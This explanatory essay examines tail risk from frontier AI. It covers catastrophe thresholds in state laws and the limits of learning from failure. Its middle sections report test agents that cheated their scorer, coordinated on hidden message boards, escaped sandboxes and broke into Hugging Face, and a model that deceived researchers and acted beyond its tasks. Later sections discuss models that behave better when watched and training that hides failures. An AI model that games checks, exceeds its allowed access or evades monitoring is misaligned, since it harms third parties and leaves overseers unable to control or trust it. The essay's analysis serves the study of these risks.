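# The risk of mass casualties from frontier AI, and the risk controls that may be missing

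## What is tail risk, and when does an AI failure count as a mass-casualty event?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and software through which it acts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both of 2026, are examples. The companies that build such systems release them in steps, watch how they fail and correct them. Critics hold that this way of working neglects tail risk, the part of a risk that lies in rare outcomes far worse than the usual ones. In its strongest short form their argument consists of four claims:

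1. AI companies learn what is wrong with their systems largely from failures.
2. Some failures of a frontier AI system could kill very many people.
3. Other industries that face rare disasters, among them nuclear power, aviation and banking, use controls made for such cases.
4. AI companies lack those controls, or have only weak versions of them.

The critics conclude that the companies should adopt the missing controls before the first disaster rather than wait to learn from it.

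Each claim can be true or false on its own, and people who reject the conclusion dispute different ones. Some doubt that AI failures could kill very many people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that terrorists will mostly use commercial and open-source tools, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If that is also true of every other route to harm, correcting faults after release may be good enough. Others accept the danger but doubt the remedy. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favours borrowing from nuclear power and aviation, but it credits risk modelling with only part of those industries' safety gains and concedes that the opacity of AI models makes it harder to give the firm guarantees that other engineers can.

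Whether AI companies lack the controls is a matter of degree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) list what protects the public elsewhere (mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a general expectation of low risk) and call the AI counterparts "nascent or absent". Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, is more positive about technical safeguards. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, he describes the safeguards for models kept on a developer's own servers as good and fairly well developed, but those for models anyone can download as much poorer.

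Even if all four claims hold, the conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that controls designed for reactors and banks would work on AI, with benefits that outweigh their drawbacks. Noam Kolt made an early version of the case in a 2024 law-review article. He argued that civil engineers do not set out to build "safe bridges" because safety is already part of building a bridge, whereas AI developers add it afterwards. He blamed competition between companies and said that much of the harm would fall on other people. This explains why controls might be missing, but it does not show that a bridge builder's methods suit a machine whose workings its makers only partly understand.

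Disagreement about these risks often starts with different views of what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) distinguishes three such views in its discussion of cyberattacks. People who see AI as a cycle of hype think the warnings are overrated. People who see it as a normal technology expect defences to spread over a couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. People who expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, believe the gravest warnings.

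### Risk and its tail

In everyday speech a risk is the chance that something bad happens. Safety engineers mean more by the word. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick proposed in 1981, as Touzet and colleagues recount, that a risk has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A full description of the risk from some activity is then a list of such triplets,

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

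where $s_i$ is something that can happen, $p_i$ is how likely it is, and $x_i$ is the damage it would do. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many product-safety standards, has a shorter version, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

By this definition, much of what AI companies measure is capability rather than risk. A score on a virology test, for example, measures what a model can do. To estimate risk from that score, an analyst also has to work out who would use the model, against whom, and what steps would lead to people being harmed. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate.

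If we rank the scenarios from mildest to worst, the tail is the far end, where the damage is enormous and the likelihood small. Many tail risks are widely recognized. Engineers can describe a reactor meltdown in detail, for example, and still expect one very rarely. Some tail risks are "black swans", a term that Kolt takes from the writer Nassim Taleb for extreme events that are hard to predict beforehand and easy to explain afterwards.

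How much the tail matters depends on its shape. Losses are fat-tailed when a few extreme events make up much of the total. Deaths on the road are not like that, since no single crash adds much to a country's yearly toll. Deaths from epidemics are, because one pandemic can outweigh decades of smaller outbreaks. A common mathematical model of a fat tail is the power law,

$$P(X > x) = (m/x)^{\alpha}$$

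which gives the share of events that kill more than $x$ people, where $m$ is the smallest toll counted. A low $\alpha$ means a fat tail. With $\alpha = 3$, the largest 1% of events cause about 5% of all deaths. With $\alpha = 1.1$ they cause about two thirds. A short record from the fat-tailed process will usually lack its biggest events, so the average toll in the record comes out too low.

Whether deaths from AI would follow such a curve is unknown, because there have not yet been AI disasters from which to estimate $\alpha$. Touzet and colleagues assume heavy tails, carrying the assumption over from other kinds of disaster. It is more plausible for harms that copy themselves, as a pathogen or a computer worm does, than for harms that do not spread.

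### A century without the disaster

Suppose that a particular failure of a frontier AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of happening, and would kill a million people. The numbers are invented for the arithmetic. The expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100 \text{ deaths a year},$$

and the chance of a whole century without the failure is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.99.$$

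A machine that kills 100 people every year has the same expected toll as the AI failure, but its makers would see the problem in the first year and could start repairs in the second. The AI failure would not happen at all in 99 centuries out of 100, and a company or regulator that relied only on the system's record would call it safe throughout those 99 centuries.

The clean record is very weak evidence about a risk this rare. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or zero. After a hundred years without an event, they should still give the 1 in 10,000 figure a probability of 49.75%, and zero 50.25%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a century without an event rules out only yearly chances above about 3%, which is about 300 times the chance in the example. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an event.

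The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays fixed, but frontier AI systems change far too quickly for that. If older models went a year without a disaster, that is even weaker evidence about the newest ones. The calculation also counts only the past record as evidence. Tests, near misses and careful analysis of how the failure would unfold can all reveal a danger that has never caused a disaster.

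A century without such a failure is consistent with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, but also with 1 in 10 million. The estimate of 100 expected deaths a year is therefore only as reliable as the 1 in 10,000 behind it, and even a small made-up probability can produce a sizeable yearly toll when multiplied by a huge number of deaths. The expected toll also doesn't settle how much to spend on prevention. By that measure alone, the AI failure is equivalent to the machine that kills 100 people a year. Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which is a judgement about values as much as about numbers.

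Safeguards can lower the expected toll without removing the tail. Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting all the safeguards. If a safeguard stops nine in ten of the failures in the example, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 100,000 and the expected toll to 10 deaths, but a failure that gets through still kills a million people. Even a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests may leave most of the tail risk in place if the remaining 1% come from the most skilled and determined people.

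### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

A mass-casualty event is one with at least dozens of deaths. "Catastrophe" has no such agreed threshold, and American state laws and surveys of experts define it with very different numbers.

Other states have followed the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or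 by evading the control of its developer or user. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

Sources give two different death thresholds for New York because the law was amended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's note, contrasts New York's 100 deaths with California's 50, which was correct for the December 2025 version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as the final version. The amending text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and sets the threshold at more than fifty people. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence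 Safety Measures Act* sets the same threshold, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted definition is virtually identical to California's and New York's.

The Belfer Center study of October 2026 took its threshold from these laws, as Casper told the Gazette. Saeri and colleagues instead used a five-step scale of harm with "catastrophic" at the top. Theirs was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasons in between.

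| Definition | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law, as in AGORA | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage | Single incident; three listed kinds of conduct |
| New York law, as in the New York State Senate text | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois law, as in the Illinois General Assembly text | Same | Same | Same |
| Belfer Center study, as in the Harvard Gazette | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in damage | Terrorism incident |
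| Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million dead | Over $100 billion in losses | Or harm to society on the scale of a civilisation |

The two thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of 20,000. An incident that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe under California's law but would be "substantial" on the Delphi scale, two steps below the top. This is partly because the thresholds serve different purposes. A legislature wants one low enough that companies have to plan for events well short of the worst, while a survey that ranks 24 kinds of risk needs a scale that can distinguish between the most severe. The legal figure also changed during drafting, as a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives it as more than 100 people.

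A probability of "catastrophic AI risk" therefore means little without the minimum death toll that defines "catastrophic". If deaths followed the power law with $\alpha = 1.1$, events with more than 50 deaths would be about 54,000 times as common as events with more than a million. Saeri and colleagues point to this effect when they compare their panel's estimates with the far lower ones (0.01% to 0.35% by 2030) from forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

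Because the legal definition includes a money threshold, an unsupervised cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property would meet it even if nobody was hurt, though it would not be a mass-casualty event. Dividing the money threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million per person in the state laws, but only $100,000 per death in the Delphi survey. An expert on the panel could therefore rate an event "catastrophic" for its financial losses even if the number of deaths was far below the threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the steps of their scale may not match across kinds of harm.

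The legal definitions are also narrow, despite their low casualty threshold. They cover only foreseeable risks, which leaves out true black swans, and they exclude lawful activity of the federal government and information available elsewhere in much the same form. The harm must come from a single incident, so deaths that accumulate across separate incidents do not count. The harm must also involve one of the listed kinds of conduct. On a plain reading, a model that gave a water company faulty advice could contribute to hundreds of deaths without meeting the definition if an engineer approved each step. The Delphi experts, by contrast, also rated slow harms such as environmental damage and inequality.

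Where the threshold is set can both help and hurt the critics' argument. At 50 deaths, it is fairly easy to believe that an AI failure could cross the threshold, but the case against learning from failure is weaker, since aviation has learned a great deal from crashes of about that size. At a million deaths, hardly anyone would accept learning from failure, but the critics then have to show that a failure on that scale can really happen. Evidence that an AI failure could kill 50 people doesn't establish the risk of one that kills a million, so an argument that relies on the first to create urgency about the second is weaker than it seems.

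### Mass casualties and human extinction

Many texts conflate mass casualties with human extinction. The Gazette's article on terrorism that kills or injures more than 50 people, for example, opens with a warning from Anthropic's share prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". A million deaths would be terrible but far short of extinction, amounting to roughly one in 8,000 people now alive. Claims about extinction also rest on different evidence, because extinction requires a process that reaches everyone and that no surviving group can stop. A released pathogen or a failed power grid could kill thousands without coming close to that. Someone can therefore think extinction by AI is far-fetched and still take the risk of mass casualties seriously.

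After a disaster that kills thousands or even millions, survivors can investigate, compensate the victims' families and change the rules. Casper says one purpose of the Belfer study is to prepare for the discussion that would follow a first attack, so that a second or third does not happen. Controls that work by paying for losses or learning from them cannot help against extinction, because no one would be left to use them.

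## How do AI companies release systems and correct their faults?

AI companies release and correct their systems step by step, a practice they call iterative deployment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has defended it since 2023 on two main grounds. The first is that a test team cannot try everything that millions of users will try, so some faults appear only after release. The second is that society can adapt gradually if a somewhat stronger system arrives every few months. Schools, courts and security teams can adjust to each one in turn, which they could not do if a company worked in private for years and then released the finished product.

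Before releasing a model, a company tests it for dangerous abilities and compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, "critical" in cybersecurity and "high" in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a report on a Russian-language technology site. The model was also OpenAI's first public one rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring, tightened its filters for dangerous requests, and offered the model to paying subscribers and software developers.

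AI companies let some users access more of a model's capabilities than others. OpenAI (2026) invites security teams to apply for "trusted access", so that they can use its models' hacking skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. For everyone else, companies surround the model with several layers of software, including standing instructions, classifiers that look for dangerous requests and programs that review the model's actions. When a fault appears in use, the company can adjust these layers or change the model itself in a later round of training.

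### Is "build, break, iterate" a fair description?

AI companies test models before release and give access in stages, and either step can stop a faulty model from reaching the public. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the results of its own tests. Critics shorten the whole process to "build, break, iterate", which leaves out both steps.

However, supporters of the method describe it in much the same words. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Holden Karnofsky (2024) says that technology companies would rather release a product quickly and improve it than perfect it first. His summary of the AI companies' approach, "build something, try it out, and improve it over time", differs mainly in not mentioning breaking things.

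Karnofsky found that the companies' risk policies were early releases too. Under these policies, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place. OpenAI marked its policy "Beta" and called its risk thresholds speculative. Google DeepMind described its policy as exploratory, and Anthropic called its policy an early iteration that would almost certainly need correcting.

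He thinks this is the best course available. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on damage to the reactor core, whereas worries about AI range from biological weapons to agents that escape human control, and in 2024 there were no cases of AI-assisted weapons attacks to study. He argues that mature methods could take decades to develop, so without rough policies, companies would realistically have almost none. He wants critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often a company revises its policy and whether it settles the open questions it lists. By that standard the companies were doing only moderately well, since he counted few public revisions by the end of 2024.

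This is a good argument against waiting for perfect rules. It is less reassuring about the dangers, because Karnofsky concedes that solid answers may come only once systems that clearly pose the risks exist. Frequent revision also doesn't always strengthen the rules. For example, Anthropic made many of the changes in its revised policy to gain flexibility. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

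Staged release also does not protect against damage that a system might do during training or testing, before anyone outside the company has access. OpenAI's agents caused such damage in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that broke into it were AI models working through long tasks with software tools, and OpenAI was testing them at the time. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI used it to learn how well its models could hack and what safeguards they would need on release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, inside isolated virtual computers known as sandboxes. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no way to reach the open internet.

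The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service, which grew into an improvised message board. On May 26 an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but its significance was not clear to the people who later had to act on it. On July 4 the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down. Security staff closed the gaps they found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

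On July 10 an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face openly visible on the internet, and by July 11 agents were inside the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside the company's systems. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

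Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders, and it made the attack public on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. The agents were still active, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert that day set off an investigation, and on July 20 investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack. On July 21, OpenAI announced its part in the attack.

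*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. It reports that OpenAI found out it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI had heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity in its first public statement, but its later timeline dates that discovery to three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

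### What the investigators found

OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model at the centre of the incident, which OpenAI never meant to release, accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for roughly 5%.

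The attack grew out of the agents' cheating on a test. Within hours of the first message on the new board, agents had a general method for producing the hidden strings without solving the tasks. Some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which suggested that the scorer would reject an answer obtained this way. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and the investigators could read it. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

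Their effort was wasted, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test system became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and training then reinforced them. Some agents wrote that the activity on the board was unethical and took no part, while others raised the same objection but carried on after another agent told them to go ahead.

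The outside investigation by METR and Redwood was narrow. OpenAI set the period it covered, and the agreement left out the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the planned repairs. METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, so their account of the agents' behaviour deserves a good deal of trust. Information about the missed signs in May and the likely effect of the new safeguards comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

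OpenAI had software that monitored the reasoning of its models, but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI's own reconstruction, the version of this software in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also measured how often its models attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when a model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The company had therefore protected its customers better than its own test environment, even though the models in that environment were doing hacking tasks with some of their safeguards removed.

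### Fixes, pauses and a second escape

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, isolated its test systems more strictly and required monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It changed its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. It also wrote clearer rules on who can halt a run. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that staff must pause the work after a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

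The pause in the title covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the newest models that OpenAI planned to release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. These measures delayed its research at considerable cost, so at least one AI company has slowed down after a failure.

An agent escaped again on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, alleges that the company detected the escape within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. If that is correct, either the 30-minute rule did not apply to this alert or staff did not follow it.

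OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of its own agents attack its defences. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed training on October 1. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, which is a weaker assurance than reporting no such route at all. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood described further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the repairs.

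In the same weeks, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's milder explanation, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, less than two months later.

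California had filed its lawsuit the day before, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. The state says the company admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. No court has yet tested the state's claims. An OpenAI spokesman objects in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the suit singles out the company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified.

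### Breaches at other companies

The spokesman is right that the problem extends beyond one company. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during security tests, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*. One of the models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. Meta has also reported that its systems hacked into places they should not have been, according to NPR.

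Government testers have seen the same behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI in August about 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

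IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. The Hugging Face incident was still the most severe it had found. According to TecnoAndroid, California's complaint also lists foreign government databases that hold sensitive health data among the agents' targets. News of such cases sometimes came late. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board.

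### Near misses, or faults found too late?

This record offers some support for iterative deployment. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, and OpenAI began repairs within days of learning what had happened. The July failure occurred in a test environment where the company had deliberately removed safeguards, and it mainly involved a model that was never released to the public. Detection also appears to have improved. In the summer, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that exposed it, whereas in September, by California's own account, OpenAI noticed within minutes. The pre-release tests that held back GPT-6.1 Astra also worked as intended.

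Other industries learned from the failures. Several American banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). Banks have since limited what their agents can access and how long the agents can work, and have prepared to keep operating if they have to shut one down. No bank had suffered such an incident by late November.

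The main argument against is that Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and only after its own systems had been damaged. OpenAI already had the evidence in late May, and it had the monitoring software, but it didn't use that software on all such tests until after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. The first repairs also left gaps. Another agent got out in September, and OpenAI then found more ways out when it attacked its own systems.

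The incidents suggest that OpenAI fixes faults quickly once it recognises them, but that until July it was poor at recognising them in its own laboratory. It has improved since then, but the evidence covers only a few months and much of it comes from the company. A fall in the number of escapes per test run would be more convincing, but the totals of 27 and 80 cannot show whether that number is falling. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge. The Hugging Face investigation did part of this, but OpenAI limited it to a single week in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

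"Near miss" is a doubtful name for the attack, because the agents took data from an outside company but did nothing that came close to killing anyone. The incident is weak evidence that AI could cause mass deaths, but much better evidence of how long a developer can take to notice that its system is doing harm. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that its agents were responsible. The delay did limited damage partly because Hugging Face's capable security team ended the intrusion on its own. California's lawsuit raises the possibility of similar attacks on power grids, emergency services and hospitals. Their operators might also have to detect and stop an attack without the AI developer's help, and not all of them have security staff as good as Hugging Face's.

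## When does learning from failure stop being safe?

Aircraft builders once worked much as AI companies do now. They flew a new aircraft until something broke, looked for the cause in the wreckage, changed the design and flew again. Safety engineers call this "fly, fix, fly". It made flying much safer over the first half of the twentieth century, though a great many pilots died in the process. The method was no longer good enough when the US Air Force began to build ballistic missiles.

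The Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s combined untried technology with explosive fuel and nuclear warheads, and their builders had few chances to learn from using them. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), each designer was responsible for the reliability of one component, and nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole missile. Faults in how the components worked together often went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the Atlas F entering service, four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles had blown up in their silos during tests.

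Engineers responded with system safety, which means looking for hazards before a machine operates rather than after it fails. They list what could go wrong with the system as a whole, trace the combinations of faults that would cause each hazard, and rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. Then they change the design or add safeguards. The Air Force wrote such requirements for its missile contractors in 1962, and in 1969 the Defense Department extended them to its other programmes through MIL-STD-882, a standard still in force. In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, argues that even specialists misdescribe the practice, and that one influential account bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

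System safety did not end the accidents. In August 1965 a fire in a Titan II silo in Arkansas killed 53 workers, enough deaths to count as a catastrophe under California's AI law. The missile engineers also had an advantage over AI developers, because they knew how kerosene burns in liquid oxygen and could work out from a drawing where a leak would be dangerous. Nobody can work out what an AI model will do from its design. The precedent is good evidence that AI developers should look for hazards early, but weaker evidence that they would find most of them.

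### What trial and error needs

Trial and error is safe if people notice the failure, the harm is limited, the effects can be undone, and there is time to correct the cause before the failure happens again. An airliner crash meets most of these conditions. It is obvious, it rarely kills anyone beyond those on board and a few people on the ground, and regulators can stop other aircraft of that type from flying while investigators work. But the deaths can't be undone, so even the aviation industry has good reason to look for dangerous faults before they cause a crash.

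Experimenters can be wrong about the limit on a test's danger. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed. The designers had calculated a limit in advance, but they wrongly assumed that lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel, would hardly react.

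Some failures take decades to show. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the fuel would not have revealed the harm to people who breathed the exhaust for years. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors soon warned of a wider danger, but governments and companies did not act on this early evidence. Even careful engineers often fail to act on such warnings. Failure to learn from earlier incidents was one of the nine most common problems in NASA's (2019) review of spaceflight accidents.

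A correction can also destroy the means of making further corrections. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve battery charging and accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the lander's antenna. They never regained contact. AI companies can withdraw a model from their own servers, but they cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

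Time matters most when failures come close together. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and a second agent later does the same elsewhere. If six months pass between the escapes, people may have dealt with the first agent before the second appears, but they have much less chance of doing so if only a few days pass. OpenAI needed nine days just to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

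### Evident and hidden failures

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, and engineers in heavy industry classify failures by whether people will. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer explains the distinction in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that opposes building superintelligence. An evident failure becomes apparent in normal operation. For example, a driver soon notices a flat tyre, and refinery staff soon notice a large leak or a pump that has stopped.

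A hidden failure goes unnoticed until someone needs the broken part, as with a flat spare tyre. In a refinery, the valve that cuts off fuel to a malfunctioning furnace may have stuck open months ago without affecting production. When the furnace does malfunction, the result is a deadly fire instead of an expensive shutdown. Safeguards are especially prone to hidden failure because most are used only in an emergency.

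The usual remedy is to test the part on a schedule. If a valve sticks at random $\lambda$ times a year on average, and technicians test and repair it every $\tau$ years, it is out of order for a fraction of about

$$\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

of the time, as long as that number is small. A valve that sticks once in 20 years and gets a yearly test is out of order 2.5% of the time. If nobody tests it, the chance that it has stuck within ten years is 39%.

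AI developers have a similar test, called a honeypot, in which they put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving its trainers and watch whether it does. Unlike a valve, though, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Developers can also train the model on the test, but the ExxonMobil engineer warns that this rewards the model for hiding bad behaviour as well as for stopping it, so failures that were visible can become hidden.

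Wentworth compares this with a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors and switch off the messages for others, leaving customers with software that fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards behaviour that people rate highly, has the same effect. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it looked to the human judge as if it was grasping the ball.

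In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that such training fixes some problems and hides others, and that it may fix enough to matter. Wentworth replied that companies would fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them. Developers can investigate how much training fixes and how much it hides by keeping some tests out of training altogether. Without such tests, a fall in incidents could mean either that the model has improved or that it has become better at avoiding detection.

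The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), arguing that safety tests are circular and, strictly speaking, useless if the model can deceive its testers. This is too strong, because only a pass loses its value. Developers still learn something when a model fails, however deceptive it is.

A dangerous product can also pass every test because nobody thought to test for the danger. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it in a garage, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans. The inventor never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of how well the generator produces power would not prompt that question, but an engineer who began with a list of hazards might well have asked it.

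### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism from 2022, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the most dangerous AI systems do not allow the repeated attempts that science usually does. If an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and its makers have misjudged its aims, nobody is left to correct the mistake. He calls the first attempt with such a system the "first critical try". When he returned to the subject in May 2026, he used the heading "Irretrievability", which is clearer because the danger is being unable to recover, and that can be as true of a fortieth attempt as of the first.

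Taken strictly, the argument applies only to extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, since the survivors of a smaller disaster can still learn from it. But relying on such lessons means accepting the harm from these disasters, most of which would probably fall on people who had no say in taking the risk.

In the best-known reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that people must get the first critical try right, but argues that they can learn beforehand. He says researchers can build small models that fail in the ways they fear, test remedies on them, and study deception in systems too weak to do much harm with it. He also expects abilities to grow gradually, so an AI able to develop a devastating technology would come after others that had done something slightly less impressive.

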